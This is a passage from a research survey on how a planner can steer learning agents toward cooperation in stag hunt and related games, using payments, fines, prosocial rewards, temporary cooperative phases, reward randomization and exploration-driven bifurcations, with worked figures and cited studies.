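These totals are finite because the agents follow a known rule. Zhang and colleagues look for a guarantee that covers every no-regret learner, an agent whose average reward approaches that of its best fixed action in hindsight. An agent's regret, R(T), is how much less total reward it has earned after T rounds than that action would have earned, counting the planner's payments. For many algorithms, regret grows like √T, so after 10,000 rounds the shortfall is around 1% of the reward range per round. The planner knows the game and a limit on regret, but not the learning algorithm, and it cannot fine the agents. It has to bring them to the target in almost all rounds while its average payment per round shrinks to zero.

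A fixed total budget cannot achieve this. Suppose the planner has M to spend and the agents' regret may grow to 2√T. In a two-action coordination game, the agents can defeat the planner as follows:

1. For the first M² rounds, they play any equilibrium of the game with the planner's payments included. This causes no regret, while the regret they are allowed grows to 2M.
2. After that, they play the worse equilibrium whenever the payments on offer leave it an equilibrium.
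3. Otherwise, they choose actions for which the planner has to pay out more than 1/2.

The planner can afford fewer than 2M rounds of the third kind, so the agents' regret stays within the allowed limit. They play the worse equilibrium in all but a limited number of rounds and still count as no-regret learners.

The planner succeeds if its total spending is allowed to grow with the number of rounds, even if more slowly. Zhang and colleagues supplement the promise of 1 described above with a small bonus α, paid whenever an agent plays its part in the target. An agent then loses at least α each time it deviates, whatever the others do, so agents with limited regret deviate rarely. The average payment to an agent is at most α plus the share of rounds in which others deviate. A larger bonus reduces deviations but costs the planner more when everyone complies.

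The best compromise sets α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T and n is the number of agents. The average payment to each agent is then at most 2√ε, and agents miss the target in at most a fraction √ε of rounds. If regret is √T, both limits shrink as T^(−1/4), so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For two agents, the limit on the average payment is 0.57 of the reward range after 10,000 rounds and 0.057 after 100 million. These are worst-case figures, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants.

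The guarantee does not cover what happens after the planner withdraws its offers. Two agents that return to hunting hare can still satisfy the no-regret condition, because hunting hare is the best reply when the other agent hunts hare. Whether cooperation lasts depends on the algorithm. It lasts under the replicator dynamics, since the population is past the threshold.

### Games with several moves and hidden information

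In a game with several moves, the planner may see what agents did without knowing what they would have done in situations that never arose. If it can observe their complete strategies, the earlier result still holds, with the same rate. If it sees only the moves they made, no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough to steer agents in every game.

Zhang and colleagues prove this with a stag hunt for n agents. The game starts in one of n + 1 equally likely situations. In n of them, only one agent chooses, and it earns 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. In the remaining one, the agents choose in turn, beginning with a random agent. Each earns 1 if all choose stag, but as soon as one chooses hare, the game ends and they all earn nothing. No agent knows which situation it is in.

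Suppose everyone hunts hare and the planner wants one agent to switch. It could pay that agent for choosing stag when alone, but the agent would keep collecting this payment after everyone had switched. The planner's only other opportunity to pay for stag is when the agent opens the group hunt with stag and the next agent chooses hare. With n agents, this happens 1/n as often as the agent choosing alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2. For 20 agents, that means more than 10, although the game's own payoffs never exceed 1.

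The solution is to let the largest payment grow with the number of rounds, T. If all agents have played their part, each gets a small bonus. If some have not, the others get a large payment. The average payment still shrinks to zero, but only in proportion to T^(−1/8), so a tenfold reduction takes 100 million times as many rounds. Results were much better in simulations. In most of the games tested, a fixed maximum payment of 8 or less brought agents using a standard algorithm for such games to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

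### Steering without knowing how the agents learn

Huang and colleagues question the no-regret assumption because it typically requires agents to process their whole history, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. Their agents update their policies using only their current policies and rewards, as in the replicator dynamics. The planner has a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. It can practise on simulated agents first, but gets only one attempt with the real ones.

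When the planner has a short list of possible learning rules, it keeps a probability for each and revises it after every update it observes. It trains a payment strategy that depends on these probabilities and on the agents' current behaviour. In the stag hunt with fast and slow learners, this strategy met the accuracy target in 99% of cases with fast learners. It cost 6.1, close to the 5.6 of the strategy trained only for fast learners. With slow learners it met the target in 87% of cases, while the strategy trained only for them did so in 99% and cost about the same. The planner had only two learning rules to tell apart, so this was an easy test of its ability to infer the rule.

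When the list is long, the planner explores first and then steers as if its best guess were correct. Huang and colleagues tested this with ten agents, some of which were greedy, meaning they learned more slowly when payments were high so that they could collect them for longer. Each agent had one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. Small payments cannot reveal these types, because a greedy agent behaves like any other until its payment passes a certain level. The planner identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps when it chose payments to expose the differences, but needed more than 300 steps with random payments.

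Huang and colleagues also steered agents in a stag hunt on a grid, where each agent was a neural network with thousands of parameters. The planner saw only the agents' recent moves. The agents learned to hunt the stag when they were paid, but settled on hunting hares without payments.

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that learns how agents behave without relying on a list of learning rules. The planner makes small random changes to the payoffs, observes how the agents respond and fits an equation to their responses. Because data are scarce, it accepts only equations in which probabilities stay valid and agents move towards actions with higher payoffs. It uses the equation to plan a series of payoff changes, applies the first one, then observes the agents again and makes a new plan.

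Their stag hunt has payoffs 4, 1, 3 and 3, which also gives a threshold of 2/3. The planner could raise three of the four payoffs by up to 2 and had four observations to learn from. It led two agents that initially hunted stag with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 to both hunt stag. Over 100 starting points, the agents' final probability of hunting stag was on average within 0.0003 of 1. The average gap was 0.66 when a small neural network supplied the equation instead and 0.78 when an unconstrained regression did, and in both cases the planner's total intervention was more than 20 times as large.

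The stag hunt suits this method unusually well because the simulated agents follow the replicator dynamics, which are polynomial, and the planner fits polynomials. It can therefore recover the agents' rule almost exactly. In matching pennies, where the agents followed a rule that is not polynomial, the average final error was about 0.1, even with 50 observations.

### Payments that grow and then fade

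A planner can also adjust its payment by a simple rule, without predicting how agents will respond. In Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024), *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, the planner adds an amount g to one payoff and changes it at the rate:

dg/dt = φ(x)g

Here φ is positive when too few agents cooperate and negative when enough do. In the running game, φ(x) = 0.8 − x would make the payment grow while fewer than 80% of agents cooperate and shrink while more than 80% do. The planner needs to know only some share of cooperators from which the population would reach full cooperation unaided, not the exact threshold of 2/3.

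Zino and colleagues prove that a payment to lone stag hunters always works in such a game, as long as somebody cooperates at the start. The payment keeps growing until hunting stag pays better, however far cooperation falls at first. Once the population is safely past the threshold, the payment fades to zero and cooperation continues.

The planner can instead add the payment when both partners hunt stag, but this makes cooperation harder to start. With 10% cooperators, g has to exceed 17, compared with 1.9 for payments to lone stag hunters, because two cooperators rarely meet. It also has to grow faster than cooperation dies out, which in the running game requires a growth rate above 2 when cooperators are very rare. The rule 0.8 − x would be too slow. Payments to successful pairs have an advantage later because they remain effective as cooperation becomes common. In a simulation by Zino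 and colleagues, these payments moved the population faster but peaked at a higher level. Zino and colleagues suggest combining the two, first rewarding early adopters and then joint adoption.

In a prisoner's dilemma, neither payment can fade completely, because the target is unstable without support. Zino and colleagues prove that no payment of this kind that shrinks to zero can guarantee reaching such a target. Payments to lone cooperators cannot maintain the target, since they have almost no effect once lone cooperators are rare. A lasting payment for mutual cooperation can maintain it, but the simplest rule only ever raises the payment and may leave it much higher than necessary.

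### Steering as one of the players

A planner that cannot change rewards may still be able to steer learners by playing the game itself. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) works out when this is possible for learners that use follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms, such as multiplicative weights. These algorithms add up the reward each action would have earned so far and favour the actions with the highest totals. A regularization term keeps them from committing to one action too quickly.

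With one learner, the controlling player can bring it from any mix of actions to any other, as long as both give every action some probability, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The controlling player has a strategy that uses all its own actions and makes the learner indifferent between all of the learner's actions.
- By varying its strategy, it can change the differences between the learner's payoffs in every possible direction.

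The running game meets both conditions. If the controlling player hunts stag with probability u, the learner's advantage from hunting stag is 3u − 2. The learner is indifferent at u = 2/3, moves towards stag when u is higher, and moves towards hare when u is lower. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives the learner a higher payoff, so no strategy of the controlling player makes it indifferent, and its cooperation can only decline.

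Steering this way lowers the controlling player's payoff while the learner rarely hunts stag. Against a learner that hunts stag 10% of the time, a player that always hunts stag earns 0.4 per round instead of the 2.1 it could earn by hunting hares. With several learners, the paper gives sufficient conditions for control but does not show that they are necessary. It also assumes that the controlling player knows the game and the learning rule.

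### Gifts between agents and payments with an end date

Agents can also pay each other. Suppose each agent in the running game learns separately whether to hunt stag and whether to give 2 to a partner that has just done so. If half the agents give at the start, the advantage of hunting stag rises by 1. But giving always lowers the giver's own payoff, so agents gradually learn to stop, and cooperation has to pass the threshold before they do.

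Under the replicator dynamics, if a share q of agents give at the start, cooperation wins when the starting share of cooperators exceeds:

(2 − 2q) / (3 − 2q)

This threshold is 2/3 when nobody gives, 1/2 when half give and 1/6 when 90% do. Gifts therefore widen the basin of attraction of mutual stag hunting, although no agent gives once cooperation is established. Givers lose little while stag hunters are rare and more as cooperation spreads, so giving declines mainly after it has helped cooperation spread.

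A larger gift helps only up to a point. If half the agents give at the start, the threshold stays above 1/3 however large the gift is, because agents also stop giving sooner when gifts are larger. Gifts that do not depend on the partner's action would not help, since the partner would also receive them when hunting hare. Sharing rewards during training can change incentives in a similar way, but a designer imposes that transfer.

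A regulator with a budget for a limited period may have to set an end date instead. Suppose 10% of agents hunt stag at the start, and the regulator pays every stag hunter for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. Each round advances the replicator dynamics by 0.01 units of time.

| Payment per stag hunter | Cooperators after round 500 | Cooperators after round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 30% | almost none |
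| 2 | 98% | almost all |

With a payment of 2, the population crosses the threshold around round 380. With a payment of 1.8, it would need about 635 rounds, so the payments stop before it crosses and the whole gain disappears. The regulator that pays 2 also wastes money, because it spends slightly more than half its total after the threshold is crossed. Ending the payments when cooperation reaches a chosen level would avoid both problems, but the regulator would have to observe the population and could not know in advance how long it would need to pay.

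### How far payments avoid punishment

A planner that uses only non-negative payments punishes nobody, in the sense that every outcome gives each agent at least what it would have received in the original game. But learners that respond only to payoff differences react to a payment for one action exactly as they would to an equal fine on every other action.

The distinction between payments and fines becomes less clear when payments end. An agent that has been earning 6 from mutual stag hunting, including a payment of 2, now earns 4. If it judges each reward against its recent average, it records a loss of 2 immediately after cooperating, much as if the planner had fined it. That could drive it away from stag hunting even though hunting hare would earn it only 3. People may react the same way when a bonus ends.

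Simulations with the replicator dynamics cannot show this effect, because those learners have no memory of past earnings. The simulations of two-action stag hunts by Huang and colleagues and by Canyakmaz and colleagues, and of a simpler coordination game by Zino and colleagues, therefore provide little evidence about whether agents with such expectations would keep cooperating. Reducing the payment gradually makes each drop smaller. Paying only lone stag hunters largely avoids the problem, since successful pairs never receive the money and so lose nothing when the offer ends.

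Someone also has to fund the payments. If the planner promises 2 to lone stag hunters, it pays out 0.18 per agent per round when 10% cooperate and 0.5 when half do. Raising the 0.18 through an equal levy on everyone would lower hare hunters' average income from 2.1 to 1.92. This amounts to a small fine on them, which the planner can avoid only by using outside money.

The agents must also believe the promise, or at least see the planner keep it. If both doubt it and hunt hare, they never find out whether the planner would have paid. If one tries hunting stag and the planner doesn't pay, that agent earns nothing and has good reason not to try again.

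A larger promise can give agents a reason to exploit it, even if it seems more convincing. Two agents earn a combined 8 per round when both hunt stag. If they instead take turns hunting stag alone, they earn a combined 3 plus the promised payment, so agents that can coordinate earn more by taking turns whenever that payment exceeds 5.

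## How a temporary cooperative phase builds trust

An agent whose partners have recently hunted stag has a reason to hunt stag too, even if nobody pays it to. A planner can create that experience in three steps:

1. Change the conditions so that the agents cooperate. The planner can change their rewards, their partners or the way they learn.
2. Keep the new conditions in place until the agents' trust, or the policies that imply it, have passed the cooperation threshold.
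3. Restore the original game.

A fine or payment that ends once cooperation has spread follows the same steps, so Baumann and colleagues tested step 3 when they switched off their planner. Other temporary phases make agents care about each other, train them in a different game or give them partners that already cooperate.

### How long the phase has to last

Suppose an agent in the running game keeps a moving average of what its partners do. After each round, it updates its trust:

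new trust = old trust + w × (observation − old trust)

The observation is 1 if the partner hunted stag and 0 if it hunted hare, and w is the weight on the latest round. Suppose an agent starts with 10% trust and a weight of 0.1. If its partners hunt stag in every round of the phase, its trust is 65.1% after nine rounds, which is below the 66.7% threshold, and 68.6% after ten. If the original game returns after nine rounds, two such agents go back to hunting hare, see each other do so and lose the trust they had gained. If it returns after ten, they keep hunting stag and their trust continues to rise.

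After n rounds of uninterrupted cooperation, trust rises from s to 1 − (1 − s)(1 − w)ⁿ. The table shows how many rounds trust takes to pass the threshold of 2/3.

| Weight on latest round | Starting trust 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 55 | 50 | 37 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Halving the weight roughly doubles the length of the phase. An agent with no trust needs at most a few more rounds than one with 10% trust. Agents that weight all past rounds equally are the hardest to change. After 100 rounds of seeing only hare hunting, such an agent needs 201 rounds of stag hunting, so a planner should act early.

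The phase also has to produce enough cooperation. If partners hunt stag in 80% of rounds, the average trust of agents with a weight of 0.1 takes 16 rounds to pass the threshold. At 60%, it never does, however long the phase lasts. A planner should also allow some margin, because seeing a partner hunt hare just once after a ten-round phase would reduce trust to 62%, below the threshold. Two extra rounds would be enough to keep trust above it.

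This agent learns by watching, but others learn only from their own rewards. *On Adaptive Emergence of Trust Behavior in the Game of Stag Hunt* used such a learner to show that trust can develop by trial and error and need not be a fixed trait. Suppose an agent keeps an average reward for each action. The averages start at 0.4 for stag and 2.1 for hare, which is what the actions earn when 10% of partners cooperate. If each new reward has a weight of 0.1 in the average, stag overtakes hare after seven successful stag hunts. The agent has to hunt stag itself during the cooperative phase, because watching others do so would not change either average.

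A different learning rule could shorten the phase. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) distinguishes finding cooperation from keeping it, and adds a "trust factor" to the learning rule to help agents keep it. In a stag hunt where hunting stag together earns 5, hunting hare earns 2 and hunting stag alone loses 5, the trust factor lowers the predicted threshold from 0.70 to 0.58. This would shorten the phase from 11 rounds to 8 for the averaging agent with 10% trust.

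### Making agents care about each other's rewards

One way to start a phase is to make agents prosocial, so that each also values its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give the partner's reward a weight of α and the agent's own a weight of 1 − α. In the running game, hunting stag always helps the partner, by 4 if the partner hunts stag and by 1 if it hunts hare. The payoff advantage of stag over hare becomes 3x − 2 + 3α, where x is the share of cooperators, so the threshold is:

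threshold = 2/3 − α

A weight of α therefore has the same effect on the threshold as a penalty of 3α. If an agent cares equally about both rewards, the threshold is 1/6. That is still too high for an agent with 10% trust, which would need to give its partner's reward a weight of more than 0.57. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against weights above one half, because an agent with such a weight may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair.

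They prove that in any two-action stag hunt, raising α for either agent enlarges the basin of attraction of mutual hunting. If α is high enough, even one prosocial agent is enough for learning to always reach mutual hunting, provided both agents sometimes hunt stag at the start. Under the replicator dynamics, selfish pairs in the running game reach mutual hunting from about 26% of starting points. This rises to about 63% if one agent cares equally about both rewards, and to about 92% if both do. The selfish partner also benefits, because it learns to hunt stag once the prosocial agent does so often enough.

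Experiments with policy-gradient learners showed a similar pattern. In a two-action stag hunt, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. The results were weaker in a grid version, where the stag moves towards the nearest agent and any agent that meets it alone loses points. While the agents were still moving at random, the agent being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, even if it was prosocial. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had an incentive to prevent its partner's loss.

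In a five-player game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, the agents coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial. One agent's low effort wastes the effort of all the others, so each agent has to trust all the others at once.

These experiments never removed the prosocial rewards, so they show how agents reach cooperation but not whether it lasts without those rewards. In the running example, it should last if both agents already hunt stag almost all the time when the rewards end.

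### Training in altered games and returning to the original

Reward randomization includes all three steps. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) train many pairs of agents, each in a version of the game with different rewards. They then test every pair in the original game and fine-tune the best one by training it further there.

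The alternative is to restart ordinary training until it succeeds. If both agents start with a probability of hunting stag below the threshold, they always learn to hunt hare. With a threshold of 2/3 and random starting probabilities, this happens in 4/9 of runs, so at most 5/9 can succeed. The limit drops to about 2% in one of the paper's examples, where an agent that hunts stag alone loses 100.

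Random payoffs give much better odds. If all four payoffs are drawn independently from the same range, then in a quarter of the altered games stag is the better action whatever the partner does. Another quarter have two stable outcomes, and agents that start at random end up hunting stag together in about half of those games. Ten altered games therefore produce at least one pair of stag hunters about 99% of the time, however risky the original game is.

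The researchers tried the method in Monster-Hunt, a grid game for two agents. The agents earn 5 each if they catch a monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and each apple is worth 2. Some of the altered games gave no reward for apples and removed the penalty for meeting the monster alone. Agents trained there often learned to stand together in one place and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning with the original rewards, they met first and then moved towards the monster together, which is the best strategy. The full procedure found this strategy in every run. Agents earned less with ordinary training, with training on a shared reward and with several methods that encourage exploration.

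The closest results to a switch-off test come from Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can surround prey together, but the larger one can also eat its partner. An agent loses reward for being eaten in the standard version of the game, but not in the aggressive version. The table gives each agent's average reward and the number of joint hunts per episode.

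| Version | Ordinary training, many pairs | Best pair from an altered game | That pair after fine-tuning in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | reward 3.8, joint hunts 1.9 | reward 3.8, joint hunts 2.2 | reward 4.3, joint hunts 2.0 |
| Aggressive | reward 3.3, joint hunts 0.0 | reward 6.0, joint hunts 1.6 | reward 8.9, joint hunts 2.0 |

In the aggressive version, the best pair came from an altered game that gave no reward for eating the other agent. After that reward was restored, the agents hunted together more. They also took turns feeding part of themselves to each other, which helped both because being eaten carried no penalty. In the standard version, joint hunting fell slightly but rewards rose, because the agents better balanced hunting together with hunting alone.

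Cooperation can therefore survive the return of the original rewards, but these results do not show how often it would, because the researchers ran each experiment only three times and fine-tuned only the best pair. A planner with a single population could not discard failures and keep only the best result.

The agents in these experiments learn by comparing each action's result with a prediction of future reward. When the original rewards are restored, those predictions are wrong because they were learned in the altered game. Tang, Yu and colleagues therefore updated the predictions before letting the agents change their behaviour, and found that this made later learning much more stable. Updating the predictions first might also help when a bonus ends.

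In a more recent test, Shcherbinin and colleagues (2026) changed the learning rule, not the rewards. They trained agents in a two-action stag hunt with a correction for the partner's learning, then removed it partway through training. Cooperation succeeded in 34 of 80 runs, compared with 33 when the correction stayed on and 25 when it was never used. The gain lasted after the correction was removed, although the differences are small for 80 runs.

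The same approach did not work with neural networks in Overcooked, a cooking game that requires two agents to work together. After a cooperative phase of fixed length, none of 25 learners succeeded, but most learners in the other conditions also scored zero. Shcherbinin and colleagues concluded that a fixed-length phase did not reliably bring the networks close enough to cooperation. They noted that a planner could instead end the phase when it observes enough cooperation.

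### Starting with a few agents

A planner may control only some of the agents. Suppose it makes a share s of a large population always hunt stag, and that 10% of the others, the learners, hunt stag at first. If all agents meet at random, hunting stag is the better choice when s + 0.1(1 − s) exceeds 2/3, so the planner has to control about 63% of the population. It can withdraw the agents it controls once more than two thirds of the learners hunt stag.

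Far fewer agents may be enough if the planner can choose well-connected ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a star network, where four of them interact only with the one in the centre. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. One prosocial agent had little influence when all the agents interacted with each other. In the running game, an agent with four equally important partners does better by hunting stag only if at least three of them hunt it too, while an agent whose only partner is the centre needs only the centre to hunt it.

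Agents that cooperate selectively can also influence a larger group. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) studied ten agents playing a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents could see whether a partner's reputation was good or bad, and a central authority gave a good reputation to those that cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones.

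Under this rule, cooperating only with good partners and universal defection are both stable, so the reputation system turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Agents that learned from their own rewards mostly ended up defecting. When the researchers fixed two of ten agents to cooperate only with good partners, the other eight reliably learned to cooperate and mostly adopted the same strategy. The required share was also about 20% in populations of other sizes.

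This result depended on the central authority. When agents had to learn how to judge each other, fixing half of them produced only 30% cooperation among the rest. Cooperation reached 80% when the learners also received a reward based on how well their own strategy would do against itself.

The fixed agents stayed in the population throughout, so it is unclear whether cooperation would continue without them. Besides setting a good example, they imposed a kind of penalty by defecting against agents with a bad reputation. An agent that cooperated with everyone would have lost its own good reputation.

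Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to guide a whole group through one agent. Their method gives this agent an extra goal and a small network that turns information about the goal into guidance. The other agents pursue only the group's main task and adapt to the guided agent's behaviour. In Hanabi, a card game where players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints, the extra goal was to follow a convention used by human players.

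Agents that learned independently with this guidance did about as well as agents trained centrally. Guiding every agent gave similar results on the main task but often failed to establish the convention. However, all the agents shared the reward for the main task, and Liu and colleagues measured success while the guidance was in place. Their results show that one agent can help a team choose between conventions, but not that it can persuade others to take a risk like hunting stag. The method also requires an accurate model of which agents influence each other.

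An agent can also join a population that already cooperates. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, propose that the agent first imitate the population's members until play is close to an efficient outcome, then commit to a strategy that gives a no-regret partner reason to continue or to switch to something even better. Because the agent imitates only at the start, it may need far less data than it would to copy the population's behaviour throughout. The paper's guarantees are theoretical.

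### Agents may treat the phase as a different game

A cooperative phase builds no trust in the original game if agents assume that what they learned applies only to the phase. If the averaging agent gives observations from the phase a fifth of their usual weight because the conditions seem unfamiliar, it needs 50 rounds instead of ten, and if it ignores them completely, no phase is long enough.

The agents in Monster-Hunt had little opportunity to make this distinction, because the altered and original games looked the same to them and differed only in their rewards. People can make it, as Duffy and Fehr (2014) found in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, where participants played a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma with anonymous partners. Groups that had cooperated in the stag hunt did not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though repetition made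 cooperation possible there, and groups that had done badly in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry that over to the stag hunt. People seem to have responded more to the current game than to their earlier experience.

Language models may not transfer cooperation to new games either. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of up to nine copies, all learning from the team's total reward. At several points in training, they tested groups of eight copies in a stag hunt that was not part of the training. The hunt succeeded only if at least six copies chose stag, while choosing hare guaranteed 4 tokens. As training went on, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

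The copies mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but they did not express more self-interest in their reasoning. One concluded after a failed hunt that it was too risky to count on enough others joining. Training on a shared reward therefore did not teach them to expect others to take this risk, and trust in this game declined. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so the shared reward may not have caused the decline. In team training, no copy could gain at the others' expense, so the model had little chance to learn how others behave when they can.

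Experience from outside a game sometimes carries over into it. In *Small Talk as a Contracting Device* (Cashman, Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt, 2023), pairs of people talked by video for three minutes before they knew which games they would play. These pairs were much more likely to reach the efficient outcome in a stag hunt played twice. The conversation gave each person information about their actual partner, which was still relevant when the game began. A planner may therefore do better to keep the same partners through the temporary cooperative phase and the original game, and to change as little as possible between the two.

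### Early cooperators can lose out

The agent that cooperates first bears most of the loss. If one agent always hunts stag and its partner is the averaging agent with 10% trust, the first agent earns nothing for ten rounds, when it could have earned 20 by hunting hare. Once the partner starts hunting stag, the first agent gains 2 per round compared with mutual hare hunting, so it recovers its loss by round 20. If the partner's weight on the latest round is 0.02, the first agent doesn't recover its loss until round 100. If the partner never adapts, the loss is permanent, and Peysakhovich and Lerer say that an agent is then better off being selfish.

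In a stag hunt, the partner has no reason to keep defecting against an agent that cooperates, since it would gain by cooperating too. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the partner can keep exploiting an agent that always cooperates.

Agents can protect themselves from exploitation by learning when to cooperate. Tang, Yu and colleagues trained an agent in Agar.io against a mixture of cooperative and competitive opponents, then switched its opponent halfway through an episode. When the opponent became competitive, the adaptive agent earned 0.7 in the second half, compared with −0.2 for an agent trained to cooperate and 0.8 for one trained to compete. When the opponent became cooperative, the adaptive agent earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the cooperative agent and 1.1 for the competitive one. The adaptive agent missed some of the gains from cooperation but avoided most of the losses from exploitation.

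A planner can also lower the stakes during the phase. If all payoffs are a tenth of their normal size, an agent that hunts stag alone loses 0.2 per round instead of 2. An agent that averages its partners' past actions comes to trust them just as quickly. But agents that learn from the size of their rewards may learn more slowly, and others may treat cooperation at low stakes as poor evidence of cooperation at high stakes.

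### The planner may need more control than a fine requires

A planner can fine an action without access to the agent's design, as long as it can observe the action and collect the money. Making an agent prosocial requires changing what it tries to achieve. Reward randomization requires the planner to train many copies of the agents and discard most of them. The optimistic learners of Christianos and colleagues don't need a temporary cooperative phase, but they do need central training. Someone who controls all the agents can provide that, but a regulator dealing with competing developers probably cannot.

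A cooperative phase can be less intrusive than this. Adding cooperative partners doesn't change the other agents' rewards or learning rules, and a short conversation requires even less control. But the planner then can't ensure that anyone cooperates. How intrusive a phase is depends on what the planner changes and on whether the agents' owners agree to it.

### Comparing a phase with penalties

No published study seems to have compared a temporary cooperative phase with penalties in the same population. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests penalties and payments on language models, but it adds them to the description of each game and includes no temporary learning period.

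The experiment by Zarov and colleagues comes closer. They also had their model play a public goods game, in which each copy decides how much to contribute to the group. Without punishment, average contributions reached 81% partway through training, fell to 31% and ended at about 50%. When copies could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Punishment was much more reliable than training on a shared reward. But the copies could still punish each other when the researchers measured cooperation, so the result does not show which intervention has the more lasting effect. The researchers also did not test punishment in the stag hunt.

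In the running game, if every agent gives its partner's reward a weight of 2/3, the payoff advantage of stag becomes 3x, the same as with a penalty of 2. Under the replicator dynamics, the prosocial phase and the penalty therefore take the population from 10% cooperators to the original threshold at the same speed, and both can end just past it. On the way, the penalty takes a total of 5.7 from the average agent, while the prosocial phase takes nothing. However, the prosocial phase requires a planner that can change what every agent cares about.

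Penalties can be just as cheap when agents know about them in advance. Two averaging agents with 10% trust both switch to stag if the planner announces a fine of slightly more than 1.7 for hunting hare. Neither agent ever pays the fine, and the planner can withdraw it after ten rounds. If the fine is too small, the agents lose the little trust they had, and after ten rounds it would take a fine of about 1.9 to change their behaviour.

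To use a fine this way, the planner has to know how large the fine must be and how long it must last. If the planner can make the agents cooperate directly, only the length of the phase matters. A fine of just over 2 works at any level of trust, but the planner can't safely end either intervention until it knows how quickly the agents learn or can see that they have passed the threshold.

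## How random exploration frees a population and later undoes the gain

Penalties, payments and cooperative phases all push agents towards stag. A planner can also disturb the bad equilibrium without favouring either action, by making every agent explore more for a while. Whether this helps depends on the game's payoffs, and exploration that continues afterwards can bring the bad equilibrium back.

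The research on this method mostly uses Boltzmann Q-learning. Such an agent keeps a running estimate Q of what each action earns, and it chooses A with probability:

e^(Q_A/T) / (e^(Q_A/T) + e^(Q_B/T))

T is the temperature, which sets the exploration rate. If A seems to earn 1 more than B, the agent chooses A 99% of the time at T = 0.2, 73% at T = 1 and 52% at T = 10. In a large population playing the running game, the share of cooperators x then follows the replicator equation with one extra term:

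dx/dt = x(1 − x)[3x − 2 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The extra term pulls the population towards an even split, and it pulls harder at higher temperatures.

### Heating and cooling

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, show how a temporary rise in temperature can have a permanent effect. In their example, player 1 earns 10 if both players choose the first action and 5 if both choose the second. Player 2 earns 2 and 4 in those cases, and both earn nothing if their actions differ. Each player can also stand for a large population. The example runs as follows:

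1. Player 1 has a temperature of 1 and player 2 a temperature of 2. They have settled near the second action, with player 1 choosing the first action 5% of the time and player 2 choosing it 14% of the time.
2. The planner raises player 1's temperature to 5. The old equilibrium no longer exists, and player 1 moves to choosing the first action about 57% of the time.
3. The planner lowers player 1's temperature to 1 again. Player 1 now chooses the first action 99.7% of the time.

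The temperatures end where they started, but the outcome is different. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. A sudden change in the number of equilibria, as in step 2, is called a bifurcation. A temperature just above 1.5 would have caused it.

Only player 1 gains. Without exploration, the pair's total payoff rises from 9 to 12, but player 2's payoff falls from 4 to 2. At the example's temperatures, player 1's average payoff rises from about 4.2 to 7.3 and player 2's falls from 3.3 to 1.5. Neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant, so the method redistributes payoff as well as raising the total. Player 1 could compensate player 2 and still gain, but the mechanism doesn't require this.

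Because the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, the planner can choose which one they reach. If it keeps player 2's temperature below about 1.44 while raising and then lowering player 1's, player 2's preference dominates and the pair returns to the second action. In a stag hunt, both players rank the equilibria the same way, so the planner can't use this method to choose between them.

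A planner that cannot set temperatures directly can use a flat tax. Taking 80% of an agent's income shrinks every payoff difference to a fifth, which has the same effect on choices as multiplying the temperature by five. The planner can return the revenue in equal shares, because this leaves the payoff differences unchanged. But the tax works only on agents that already explore, because an agent that always picks the better action will keep picking it at any tax rate below 100%.

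Yang, Piliouras and Basanta also consider exploration that never stops. In one of their games, each equilibrium gives the two players a total of about 1, while the best outcome gives 2 but is not an equilibrium. If one player keeps choosing at random, the total settles at about 1.5, but this gain lasts only as long as the exploration continues.

### Moving a population off a wasteful technology

Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, apply the method to a population stuck with an inferior technology. Each user earns the share of the population that uses the same technology, and users of the wasteful one also pay a cost γ. If everyone uses the wasteful technology, nobody gains by switching alone. The planner's intervention has four phases:

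1. **Lock-in.** Everyone starts with the wasteful technology. As the temperature rises, some agents try the efficient one, but an equilibrium with a wasteful majority remains.
2. **Tipping point.** At a critical temperature, this equilibrium merges with the threshold that separated the two basins of attraction.
3. **Collapse.** Just above the critical temperature, both disappear. The only remaining equilibrium has a minority of wasteful users. In the paper's illustration, their share falls from 69% to 15%.
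4. **Cooling.** The population is now in the basin of the efficient technology, so when the temperature returns to zero, everyone adopts it.

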